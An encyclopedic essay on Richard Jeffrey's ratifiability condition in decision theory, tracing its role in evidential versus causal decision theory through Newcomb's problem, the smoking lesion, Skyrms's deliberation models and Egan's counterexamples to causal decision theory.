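# Ratifiability in decision theory: Jeffrey's condition, its problems and its later uses

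## What does ratifiability require, and what was it meant to fix?

Ratifiability is a condition on rational choice that the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) added to decision theory in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Roughly, an act is ratifiable if it still looks best to you once you suppose that you have decided on it. The theory in the first edition (1965) gave what Jeffrey came to regard as the wrong answer to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, and he hoped the condition would correct this without bringing in the notion of cause. He later gave up on this solution, but others have kept the condition for their own purposes.

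### Two ways to value an act

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the available acts, the circumstances that affect how each act turns out, and the value of each outcome. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The dispute behind ratifiability is about which probabilities to use.

Take a student who wonders whether to study for an exam, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whatever he does. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of 1954 gives each circumstance a single probability, could avoid the mistake only by requiring a careful choice of circumstances.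 Jeffrey let the probabilities vary with the act. The advantage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that the agent can describe her problem just as she sees it. Jeffrey's formula is

V(A) = Σ P(K|A) · v(A & K)

where K runs over the circumstances, P(K|A) is the probability of K conditional on the act A, and v(A & K) is the value of doing A in circumstance K. Suppose that passing is worth 100, that studying costs 10, and that the student's chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Then V(study) is 80 and V(not study) is 30, and he should study. The rule that you should choose the act with the highest V is evidential decision theory, or EDT.

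EDT works here because studying helps cause a pass. But P(K|A) only measures how strongly A indicates K, and an act can indicate something it does not help cause. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this difficulty famous in 1969 with a problem he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already guessed which you will do. If it guessed that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

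| | You take one box | You take two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresaw one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor foresaw two boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and count each dollar as one unit of value. Then

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and a follower of EDT takes one box. The result hardly depends on the predictor's skill. With a 90% predictor, Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gets 900,000 against 101,000. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, a later book chapter, points out that one-boxing has the higher V as long as your choice shifts the probability of the million by more than 0.001, which takes only a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time.

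Yet the money is in the box or it is not, and either way two boxes hold $1,000 more than one. Causal decision theory (CDT) turns that thought into a rule. Its followers choose the act with the highest

U(A) = Σ P(K) · v(A & K)

in which each K must now be a state in a strict sense, a way the world may be that your act does not causally influence. The probabilities no longer vary with the act. If p is your probability that the million is there, U(one box) is 1,000,000p and U(two boxes) is 1,000,000p + 1,000, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever p may be.

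Jeffrey's chapter includes a version of the problem based on a real scientific hypothesis. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jeffrey supposes that 20% of people with the bad version of the gene and 1% of the rest get cancer, whether they smoke or not, and that people with the bad version smoke more. On his figures, a smoker who does not know his genes should put his chance of cancer at 9.3% if he goes on smoking and 2.5% if he quits. Under EDT that difference counts in favour of quitting, even though on Fisher's hypothesis quitting would not improve his health.

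Examples of this kind persuaded Jeffrey that his 1965 rule sometimes chose wrongly. The trouble arose, he wrote, where people take a decision to be "merely symptomatic" of something they would bring about or prevent if they could (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*). He accepted that in Newcomb's problem you should take both boxes. The obvious response was to adopt CDT, but that would have meant giving up what Jeffrey saw as one of his theory's main virtues, its absence of causal notions, as Joyce explains in the biographical article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*. *The Logic of Decision* even has a section headed "Our Theory Is Noncausal". Jeffrey therefore looked for a way to reach the causal answer with evidential tools.

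### Jeffrey's condition

Jeffrey used the agent's knowledge of her own decision. Your choice is evidence about what the predictor did, and once you have decided, you already have that evidence and can evaluate the options again using it. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a decision is ratifiable if the act you have decided on has the highest expected value by the probabilities you think you would have after finally deciding on it. Jeffrey also gave what he called a romantic version: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

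Ratifiability only makes sense if deciding on an act and performing it are different things. In Jeffrey's theory, the probability of K given B is P(K & B) divided by P(B), which is undefined when P(B) is zero. If you suppose that you perform A, the probability that you perform the rival act B drops to zero, so B has no defined expected utility to compare with A's. If you suppose only that you have finally decided on A, B keeps a small positive probability, because something may come between the decision and the act. In Jeffrey's examples, death or a stroke might stop a prisoner from confessing after he has decided to, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal might make him confess after he has decided not to. A change of mind doesn't count, because the decision is supposed to be final.

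Jeffrey's main illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves four years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each thinks the other is much like himself, so he treats his own choice as strong evidence of the other's. EDT therefore recommends silence, since a prisoner who stays silent will probably serve one year and one who confesses will probably serve four. But suppose he has finally decided on silence. He is nearly sure that the other is silent too, and Jeffrey stipulates that confessing despite this decision would give him no further evidence about the other. He would then expect to go free if he confessed and to serve a year if he stayed silent, so he cannot ratify silence. If he has instead decided to confess, he expects the other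 to confess too. He can ratify this decision, because confessing would mean four years and staying silent would mean ten.

Joyce's *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* sets out the procedure in two steps. You first discard every act that you could not ratify, and then you choose the act with the highest expected value among those that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first step settles the choice. The second matters when several acts survive. For example, suppose a demon who never errs predicts which of two buttons you will press. It puts $1 behind the first button if it predicts you will press that one, or $2 behind the second if it predicts you will press that one. If you have settled on the first button, you believe that the money is there and see nothing to gain by switching, and the same goes for the second. Both choices are therefore ratifiable, and you choose the second because it has the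 higher expected value.

The first step gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem only if knowledge of your decision screens off the act from the state. This means that once you know what you have decided, actually doing it gives you no further evidence about the prediction (or the gene, or the other prisoner). Jeffrey had come to doubt that this always holds by the time he finished the second edition.

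### Skyrms's definition

Jeffrey had stated his condition in words. The philosopher Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gave it a precise form, which he did not claim as new but thought the only one that made sense in his framework. It needs one more formula, for the causal expected utility of an act B on the supposition that you do A:

U(B|A) = Σ P(K|A) · v(B & K)

U(B|A) is the expected utility of doing B, calculated with the beliefs about the states that you would have on learning that you do A. When B is A itself, this equals V(A), the evidential value of A. Skyrms calls an act A ratifiable when V(A) is at least as great as U(B|A) for every alternative B. The test therefore compares the evidential value of A with the causal utilities that its alternatives have under the beliefs that go with A.

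In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, someone who supposes that she takes one box gives the million a probability of 0.99. On that supposition,

U(two boxes|one box) = 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000

which is more than the 990,000 of V(one box). If she supposes that she takes both boxes, the probability of the million is 0.01, and

U(one box|two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000

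which is less than the 11,000 of V(two boxes).

| Supposition | Value of one box | Value of two boxes | Is the supposed act ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | 990,000 | 991,000 | No |
| You take two boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 | Yes |

A follower of EDT compares the 990,000 in the first row with the 11,000 in the second. To test for ratifiability, you compare figures only within a row, and in each row taking two boxes yields 1,000 more. A more accurate predictor would not make one-boxing ratifiable, because no probabilities over the states can make an act ratifiable when another act does better in every state.

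The table also shows why somemight reject the repair. An agent who takes both boxes, which is the ratifiable choice, expects $11,000, while an agent who takes one expects $990,000. Defenders of one-boxing think this difference shows they are right. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that by the time you choose, taking both boxes will get you $1,000 more than taking one. Ratifiability doesn't settle this dispute. It counts as a correction to EDT only for someone who, like Jeffrey, already thinks one-boxing is a mistake.

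Skyrms's definition depends on a proper choice of states, as the example of the student and his exam shows. Suppose the states are "he passes" and "he fails". If we suppose that the student studies, his chance of passing is 0.9, and with that held fixed, idleness is worth 90 and studying 80. Studying would then be unratifiable and idleness ratifiable, which repeats the student's original fallacy. The error is to hold fixed something that studying changes. Better states would be "he passes only if he studies", "he passes either way" and "he fails either way", because they describe how the result depends on his act and are not themselves affected by it. Suppose their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Idleness is then worth 30 and studying 80, whichever act we suppose he chooses, so only studying is ratifiable.

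Jeffrey's own comparison doesn't need such states. Sobel writes it as a comparison between the value of performing A and the value of performing B, each given a final decision to do A. If the student has decided to study but something keeps him from it, his chance of passing drops to 0.3, so studying wins by 80 to 30, and the only states needed are "pass" and "fail". The probabilities change with the act performed, as they should when the act has effects, but they can also change when the act is merely a sign of something it doesn't affect. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor foresees slips as well as decisions. Someone who had decided on one box but somehow took both would then conclude that the opaque box was probably empty. On Jeffrey's comparison, one-boxing would win by about 990,000 to 11,000 and would be ratifiable. On Skyrms's definition it would still not be ratifiable, because switching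 to two boxes doesn't change the beliefs about the states.

Other causal decision theorists have distinguished the decision from the act in different ways. In the mid-1980s, Paul Weirich and William Harper had the agent suppose that she performs the act, rather than that she decides on it. One reason to do this is that a decision can have consequences that the act lacks. For example, driving through a flooded stretch of road may save you time, but if you decide to do it, you may only end up with a swamped car. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses causal utilities, as Skyrms does, and has the agent suppose the decision. He asks what utilities she expects to assign once she has irrevocably made it.

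### The return of causation

Jeffrey wanted to do without causal notions, but Skyrms's definition relies on them. To apply it, an agent must first separate what her act can influence from what it cannot. If she can do that, she has everything she needs for CDT and gains nothing by testing for ratifiability. Skyrms himself observes that the simplest way for her to find the right act is to maximise causal expected utility directly.

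Jeffrey's own comparison uses no causal vocabulary, and Sobel grants that its only new primitive is the decision, as something distinct from the act and prior to it. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, still argues that ratificationist arguments, where they are valid, "implicitly presuppose causal decision theory". It is unclear why an agent who cares only about good news would look at her options again after supposing a decision. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is excellent news. If she marks it down because she would then want the extra thousand, she cares about what the second box would add to a sum already in place, which is a causal concern. Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, reaches a similar conclusion formally, by showing that a theory of counterfactual beliefs yields the structure behind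 Jeffrey's notion more directly.

The objection is hard to resist as a verdict on Jeffrey's original purpose, although his theory was perhaps never as free of causal judgment as he hoped. Skyrms notes that even to list her available acts, an agent must identify the propositions she has the power to make true, which already takes causal judgment.

Skyrms still valued ratifiability for the questions it raised about deliberation, about what follows when rational agents know themselves, and above all about equilibrium. A ratifiable act is a kind of equilibrium, since you would have no incentive to abandon it on learning that you were going to choose it. Whether this stability is any sign of a rational choice is open to dispute. Rabinowicz (1988), who had once given it some weight, came to think in *Ratifiability and stability* that it provides no reason for or against an option. But the same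 idea had already played a part in game theory. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1987 that players with common knowledge of their rationality must be in a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which nobody who privately learns her own part would gain by departing from it. Skyrms found ratifiability at the centre of this argument, although Aumann had not singled it out and had no contact with the philosophers who were debating it.

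## Does knowing your own decision make the evidential and causal theories agree?

Jeffrey's test relies on self-knowledge to screen off the act from the state. The main argument that it can do this is the tickle defence. Philosophers usually illustrate it with the smoking lesion, a variant of Fisher's example. A lesion causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself does no harm. A follower of EDT seems bound to quit, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. But suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, a kind of mental tickle. She can tell whether she has the craving, and once she knows, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

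### Eells and Jeffrey on self-knowledge

A hidden cause may not produce a noticeable tickle. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent does not need one, because she knows her own beliefs and desires. He concluded that EDT, properly applied, recommends the same acts as CDT. Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) sets out Eells's reasoning in terms of probabilities. Let C be the lesion, A the act of smoking, S cancer, and T a full description of the smoker's beliefs and desires.

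1. The lesion can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, it makes no difference to how likely she is to smoke, so P(A|T & C) = P(A|T & not-C).
2. She knows T, so for her P(T) = 1, and the equation reduces to P(A|C) = P(A|not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(C|A) = P(C|not-A). Smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion.
4. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion, so P(S|A) = P(S|not-A).

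Suppose a smoker's knowledge of her own desires leads her to think she has a 50% chance of having the bad version of Fisher's gene. On Jeffrey's figures, her chance of cancer is then 10.5%, midway between 20% and 1%, whether she smokes or quits. Since she enjoys smoking, it is now the better choice under EDT.

The first step would fail if the lesion changed how she reasons rather than what she wants. Eells assumed that a rational agent would dismiss this possibility because she would expect her training and the other causes of her rationality to outweigh any such influence.

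Jeffrey had made a similar argument in 1981 without mentioning common causes. He pointed out that you act on the beliefs and desires you have at the end of deliberation, and by then you know what you have decided. A prisoner who knows his own decision knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will know after acting, so he learns almost nothing from the act itself. In this version the anticipated decision screens off the act from the other prisoner's choice, whereas Eells had relied on knowledge of existing motives. Jeffrey's condition also demands less of the agent, who only has to suppose that she has decided and work out what she would then believe. According to Sobel, Eells thought this might be part of its attraction, since a decision theory should also serve less sophisticated people.

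*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) gives an example of how such knowledge can dissolve a Newcomb problem. The predictor uses only present-day methods. It sorts people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height and brain volume, and predicts one-boxing for a fixed proportion of each category. In one case, 80% of people are in a first category, where 5% would take one box, and 20% are in a second, where 55% would. The predictor predicts one-boxing for 13.9% of the first category and everyone in the second, which makes it right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. The payoffs are those of the standard problem.

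| What you know | V(one box) | V(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the predictor is 77% accurate | 770,000 | 231,000 |
| That you are in the first category, and how it is treated | 139,000 | 140,000 |
| That you are in the second category, and how it is treated | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

Once you know your category and the proportion that goes with it, your choice is no longer evidence about the box, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Neal concludes that you no longer face a Newcomb problem. But you need to know whatever the predictor relied on, and you may not be able to learn this by introspection. Most people know their height, but few know their brain volume or which gene variants they carry. Someone who has no idea which category she is in still faces a Newcomb problem, even if she knows how the predictor treats each category.

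### Hidden motives and correlated slips

David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, granted that the tickle defence rules out Newcomb problems for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he denied that decision theory should apply only to them. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence a person's choices, or she may be unable to tell how strong her desires are until she acts, and she still needs to know what to do. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an online post, uses artificial agents that can't introspect so that the tickle defence won't apply to them. Huttegger answers that CDT is demanding too, since its followers must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that we should compare the best versions of both theories. This seems fair if the question is which ideal is better, but it doesn't help Lewis's partly rational smoker, who should still quit according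 to EDT.

Even complete self-knowledge may not lead to the right act. In an example of Sobel's, you are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen, too briefly for you to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. You are nearly sure that you will go to the lobby if and only if this signal prompts you. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends it. As you become surer that you will go, you become surer that there is popcorn. By the end, your confidence that there is popcorn may no longer depend on whether you actually go, which is the independence that Eells promised. Yet you are going to the lobby even though you started with good reason to expect no popcorn there.

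In Newcomb's problem, independence is enough to produce the causal answer because taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, whereas going to the lobby is better only if there is popcorn. Applying CDT to your final beliefs would also lead you there, but the outcome is absurd because you acquired those beliefs just by deliberating about what you wanted.

Bas van Fraassen came up with the case that changed Jeffrey's mind, which is often described as a prisoner's dilemma with a clone. Jeffrey had stipulated that a slip between decision and act tells a prisoner nothing about the other prisoner. In van Fraassen's case, whatever makes one of them slip is likely to make the other slip too. Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess. He expects the other to confess as well, which means four years each. If he somehow stayed silent, he would infer that the other had also slipped,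 and he would expect only one year. On Jeffrey's comparison, then, confessing is not ratifiable. If he has instead decided to stay silent, he expects one year, and if he slipped and confessed, he would expect four. Silence is therefore ratifiable, although Jeffrey was still sure that the prisoner should confess.

Better self-knowledge would not help this prisoner. Armendt explains in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) that a slip doesn't result from the prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation, so he could know all of these perfectly and still find that his act was evidence of the other prisoner's act. Skyrms's definition gives the right answer, but only by using the causal distinction that Jeffrey hoped to avoid.

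Sobel finds the case far-fetched, since it is hard to see why accidents of the kind Jeffrey had in mind, such as a stroke, should happen to both prisoners or neither. But he accepts that a merely possible case is enough to refute a general rule. Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1986 that standards of rational choice apply only when the agent believes that the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome. If she thinks that her act will match the other prisoner's whatever she decides, there is little point in deliberating. Armendt answers that this is true only in extreme cases. Correlated slips can be rare, and as long as her decision makes a real difference to what she does, she has a use for decision theory. This seems right, and it means that EDT gives the wrong advice in at least some genuine decisions.

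### What Skyrms proved

An agent who knows enough about how she will decide must expect to choose a ratifiable act. Skyrms proved this for an agent who will receive one of a finite number of pieces of information before she decides, perhaps by thinking the problem over. She knows that she will update her beliefs on it and then maximise causal expected utility. She also knows which act she would choose in each case, including how she would break a tie.

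If there is some chance that she will choose A, then A must be the best act given at least one of the possible pieces of information. Supposing that she does A amounts to supposing that she has received one of the pieces that would lead her to choose it. Since A is best given each of these, it is also best given only that she has received one of them. So A is best supposing that she does it, which makes it ratifiable.

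In Newcomb's problem, this means that she must be certain from the start that she will take both boxes. V(one box) is then undefined, because it depends on probabilities conditional on an act to which she gives probability zero, so EDT cannot recommend one-boxing. Aumann's theorem about games uses the same reasoning. For each player, the states are the possible acts of the others. If all the players meet the conditions of the lemma, each expects to choose a ratifiable act. If they also begin with the same probabilities, they are in a correlated equilibrium. If they already know what they will all do, they are in a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's act is a best reply to the acts of the others.

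The lemma assumes an agent who already maximises causal expected utility, so it does not show that followers of EDT will reach the causal answer. Jeffrey and Eells needed a reason to think that V and U come to agree as an agent deliberates, but Skyrms showed that nothing can guarantee this. His counterexample, the Nice Demon, has the same structure as the earlier two-button case, in which an unerring demon predicts which button you will press and puts $1 behind the first or $2 behind the second to match. Suppose your initial probability is 0.9 that you will press the first button and find $1, and 0.1 that you will press the second and find $2.

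Skyrms requires that your deliberation be coherent, so that nobody could use the changes in your probabilities to sell you a set of bets on which you were bound to lose. He also requires that the probabilities of the states given each act change continuously, which rules out a miraculous jump into agreement at the last moment. Coherence prevents you from ever coming to doubt the demon's accuracy. At the start you assign probability zero to the demon making a mistake, so you would give away a bet that pays $1 if it makes one. If you later assigned a mistake some positive probability, you would pay to get the bet back, and would lose money for certain. V(first) therefore stays at 1 and V(second) at 2 throughout your deliberation.

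| | First button | Second button |
|---|---|---|
| V throughout deliberation | 1 | 2 |
| U if you settle on the first | 1 | 0 |
| U if you settle on the second | 0 | 2 |

Neither of the last two rows matches the first, so V and U disagree whichever button you decide on. The disagreement can also affect what you do. On your initial probabilities, U is 0.9 for the first button and 0.2 for the second, so CDT recommends the first and EDT the second. Ratifiability can't remove the conflict, because both acts are ratifiable. Skyrms allows that a defender of the programme might deny that suitably rational agents would start with such probabilities. Without an argument of that kind, we can hope for agreement only in particular problems, such as Newcomb's.

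### Screening off as a process

Skyrms doubted that the two theories would agree even in Newcomb's problem. In the early 1980s he built a model in which the agent's probability of taking two boxes rises while V(two boxes) is higher than V(one box) and falls while V(two boxes) is lower. Following Eells and Jeffrey, he also assumed that her choice becomes weaker evidence about the million as she grows more certain of what she will do.

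An undecided agent's choice shifts the probability of the million by much more than 0.001, so one-boxing has the higher V and she moves towards it. As she becomes more certain, the shift shrinks. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts have the same V and she stops. If she went further, two-boxing would have the higher V and she would move back. She therefore stays, in Skyrms's words, "almost sure that one box is the way to go". She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she was nearly certain of it at the start.

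Eells responded by giving the agent a sense of urgency, which makes her avoid indecision as time runs out. Huttegger thinks this turns EDT into a new theory, and he prefers to change the assumption about evidence. In his model, as the agent learns about her own inclinations, her choice becomes weaker and weaker evidence about the million, whether or not she is becoming more certain what she will do. She goes on thinking at the point where Skyrms's agent stops, because the act and the state are still correlated and she has more to find out. Once her choice shifts the probability of the million by less than 0.001, two-boxing has the higher V, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes. This happens from almost any starting point.

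The model shows that evidential deliberation can lead to two-boxing, but it assumes that the correlation weakens rather than deriving this from EDT. Huttegger defends the assumption for an agent who acts "with integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her values and the decision rule she accepts. If she thinks the predictor knows something about her decision-making that she can't discover herself, the correlation may survive all her deliberation, and she may take one box. Huttegger doesn't consider this belief irrational, though he thinks it is uncomfortable for an agent to hold. The belief is also natural when the predictor is as good as Newcomb's. Khan has since found that the model does not straightforwardly reconcile the two theories in problems where leaning towards either act makes the other look better.

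### Jeffrey's later view

Jeffrey gave up on ratifiability as a solution. When he published the condition in 1983, he wrote that it gave the right answer in many of the troublesome cases but "alas! not all", an aside that Sobel thinks he added at the last minute. In later work, he argued instead that Newcomb problems are not decision problems.

Jeffrey argued that when you make a decision, you treat the probabilities of your acts as yours to change, while the probabilities of the states given each act stay constant. The student with an exam can do this, since his chances of passing with and without study don't depend on how likely he is to study. But a Newcomb problem gives you too much information for this. Suppose that the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take two boxes and 99% of those who take one, and also that 99% of the people it expects to take two boxes do so. Together,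 these figures imply that your own probability of taking two boxes is 50%. To decide, you must become more certain of what you will do, and then you can't keep all three figures.

In Fisher's case, the probabilities given the gene stay constant. On Jeffrey's figures, a smoker with the bad version has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a smoker with the good version has a 50% chance. If you believe this about yourself, you are not so much making up your mind as "trying to discover how it is already made up". Jeffrey compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs all the way round to its starting point, in which each step makes sense but the whole is impossible. This diagnosis is more convincing for an addict who has failed to quit several times than for someone with two boxes in front of her. Jeffrey admitted that she can surely take whichever she likes,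 and he thought this made the original problem so bizarre.

Joyce disagrees with Jeffrey on both points. He finds Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability uncompelling, although he thinks that valid arguments from ratifiability rely on CDT anyway. *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains that the claim that Newcomb problems are not decisions depends on a model of deliberation in which the probabilities of outcomes given acts must stay constant. Joyce rejects this model. An agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so making up her mind creates new evidence about her act, which can outweigh any earlier statistics. Someone who starts with a 50% probability of taking both boxes can decide to take them, and she then has excellent reason to expect that she will. If Joyce is right, she faces a real choice, and Newcomb's problem is still a counterexample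 to EDT for anyone who thinks she should take both boxes.

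## What if no option is ratifiable, or the wrong one is?

Anyone who thinks you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can adopt CDT, but CDT has troublesome cases of its own. The philosopher Andy Egan described several in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). In each case, an act is evidence about its own effects, and CDT seems to require its followers to ignore that evidence. Jeffrey designed ratifiability to repair EDT, but it has also been proposed as a way to repair CDT in such cases.

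### Egan's counterexamples

In the Psychopath Button case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live alongside them than die. He is confident that he isn't one and that only a psychopath would press the button.

Pressing doesn't turn Paul into a psychopath, so CDT uses his present beliefs about whether he is one. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, values pressing at −90 if Paul is a psychopath and 10 if he is not, and doing nothing at 0. If Paul puts his chance of being a psychopath at 5%, pressing has a causal expected utility of 5, so CDT seems to recommend it. Egan thought this was clearly the wrong answer, because pressing would show that Paul is probably about to kill himself.

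Another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion, shows why ratifiability might not help. In Joyce's version, which adds numbers, you have a gun aimed at King Alfred. If you kill him, his brother will bring about a golden age, but if you shoot and miss, Alfred will have you tortured. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. The lesion also gives 70% of them the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion never miss, but only 10% of them shoot. You think there is a 30% chance that you have it.

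| | You have the lesion | You do not |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −10 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

On your initial beliefs,

U(shoot) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

and CDT seems to favour shooting. But 28% of people in your position shoot (21% with the lesion and 7% without it), so the probability that you have the lesion, given that you shoot, is 0.21/0.28, or 0.75. Given that you refrain, it is only 0.125. Therefore

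U(shoot|shoot) = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5

U(shoot|refrain) = 0.875 × 10 + 0.125 × (−10) = 7.5

Refraining is worth 0 in both cases. If you suppose you shoot, refraining looks better, and if you suppose you refrain, shooting looks better, so neither act is ratifiable. A rule that forbids all unratifiable acts permits nothing here, while a rule that forbids them only when you have a ratifiable alternative permits both. Egan thought you should refrain, and neither rule gives that answer.

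Decision theorists already knew of unstable problems like this. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, Death has told you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is very good at predicting where people will be, has already decided where to wait. Whichever city you choose, you will wish you had chosen the other. Gibbard and Harper accepted this result. If the cities are otherwise alike, nothing favours either, so it is hard to see what else a theory could offer. Egan's cases are harder for CDT because one of the unratifiable acts looks clearly better than the other.

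### Falling back on another standard

Egan considered a remedy called lexical ratificationism. If any options are ratifiable, you choose the one among them with the highest V. If none is, you choose the option with the highest V. In Murder Lesion, V(shoot) is −5 and V(refrain) is 0, so you refrain. Paul doesn't press his button for the same reason.

Egan rejected the rule because of a case he credited to Anil Gupta. You can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would generally do better with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers would do better with cigars. Both groups would do even worse if they gave up smoking. Nonsmokers are generally best off as they are. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option, yet it seems wrong to make you abstain merely because each kind of smoker should have chosen what the other smokes.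 Egan concluded that such cases defeat every form of ratificationism.

Skyrms raised this objection in 1984, before Egan's paper, and Schwarz gives a version with money in *Back to ratificationism?*. You may open a black box, a white box or neither. A nearly perfect predictor has filled the boxes according to what she predicted you would do.

| | She foresaw black | She foresaw white | She foresaw neither |
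|---|---|---|---|
| Open black | $2 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Open white | $1,000,000 | $1 | $0 |
| Open neither | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |

If you suppose you open either box, you expect far more money in the other one. If you suppose you open neither, you expect both to be empty and are glad to have the cent. The lexical rule therefore requires you to take the cent, although you could be almost certain of at least a dollar by opening a box. Without the third option, you would have followed the rule and opened the black box for $2, so adding an option worth one cent has cost you nearly $2.

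Johan Gustafsson replied to Egan in *A Note in Defence of Ratificationism* (2011) with a revised rule that was designed to give the intuitive answer in Gupta's case as well as in the Psychopath Button. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* sketches a repair that applies the test to groups of options. If you suppose that you will open one box or the other, opening a box is worth far more than a cent, so "open a box" is ratifiable as a group even though neither of its members is. You choose the best ratifiable group and discard everything outside it. This removes the cent, and in Gupta's case it would remove abstaining, but you still have to choose between the two boxes or the two ways of smoking, and neither member of the pair is ratifiable.

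### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Joyce and Frank Arntzenius thought that Egan had misunderstood what CDT requires. On their view, you should not act on your initial utilities when you could still learn something relevant by deliberating. Joyce holds that you must always evaluate your acts by the causal utilities that your current beliefs give them. But he says you should act on those evaluations only once you have taken account of all the available evidence about what your acts would cause, and only if you can then expect to do what you judge best.

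In Murder Lesion, your initial preference for shooting fails these conditions because it depends on your thinking that you are unlikely to shoot. When you notice that you prefer to shoot, you become more confident that you will, and so more confident that you have the lesion, which makes shooting look worse. If you then become too confident that you won't shoot, shooting looks better again. Following Skyrms's model of deliberation, Joyce has you adjust your beliefs until the two acts have the same utility. Since the utility of shooting is 10 minus 20 times the probability of the lesion, this happens when that probability reaches 0.5.

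How likely you then are to shoot depends on which probabilities you hold fixed. You end up 60% likely to shoot if you keep the probabilities of the lesion given each act, and 40% likely if you keep the probabilities of shooting with and without the lesion. Joyce leans towards the second approach because it treats your choice as partly an effect of the lesion, but he has no principled argument against the first.

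He rejects both of Egan's claims, that CDT tells you to shoot and that only refraining is rational. He holds that at the equilibrium you may do either. The weakness of this reply is that whichever act you pick is still unratifiable. On the 40% figure, the probability of the lesion given that you shoot is 0.875, so once you settle on shooting, its expected utility drops from 0 to −7.5 and you wish you had refrained. If you settle on refraining instead, the expected utility of shooting rises to 5.

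Joyce and Arntzenius disagree about whether you may choose an act you expect to regret. Arntzenius's *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2008) treats foreseeable regret as a sign that something has gone wrong. If you expect only new evidence to change your desires, your desires today should already be the average of those you expect to have. He seems to treat the equilibrium as a set of beliefs about what you will do, under which neither act looks better. Joyce lets you pick an act you know you will regret, provided you first used all your evidence. Joyce's slogan is that decision theory "evaluates states of mind, not actions". This keeps CDT consistent, but it won't satisfy people who wanted to know whether to shoot.

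Paul is in equilibrium when he is 90% confident that he won't press. His chance of being a psychopath is then 10%, and pressing and doing nothing are both worth 0. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, objects that Paul can't be fairly sure he will do one thing while he is indifferent between it and the alternative, unless he has given up his agency. Schwarz answers with the example of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive stacks of hay. The ass can settle on one stack and be confident of eating it while remaining indifferent. The comparison isn't exact, because Paul would stop being indifferent if he settled on either act. Schwarz also suggests that some process below conscious reasoning may have to choose for Paul, so that he controls his state of indecision but has only probabilistic control over what his body does.

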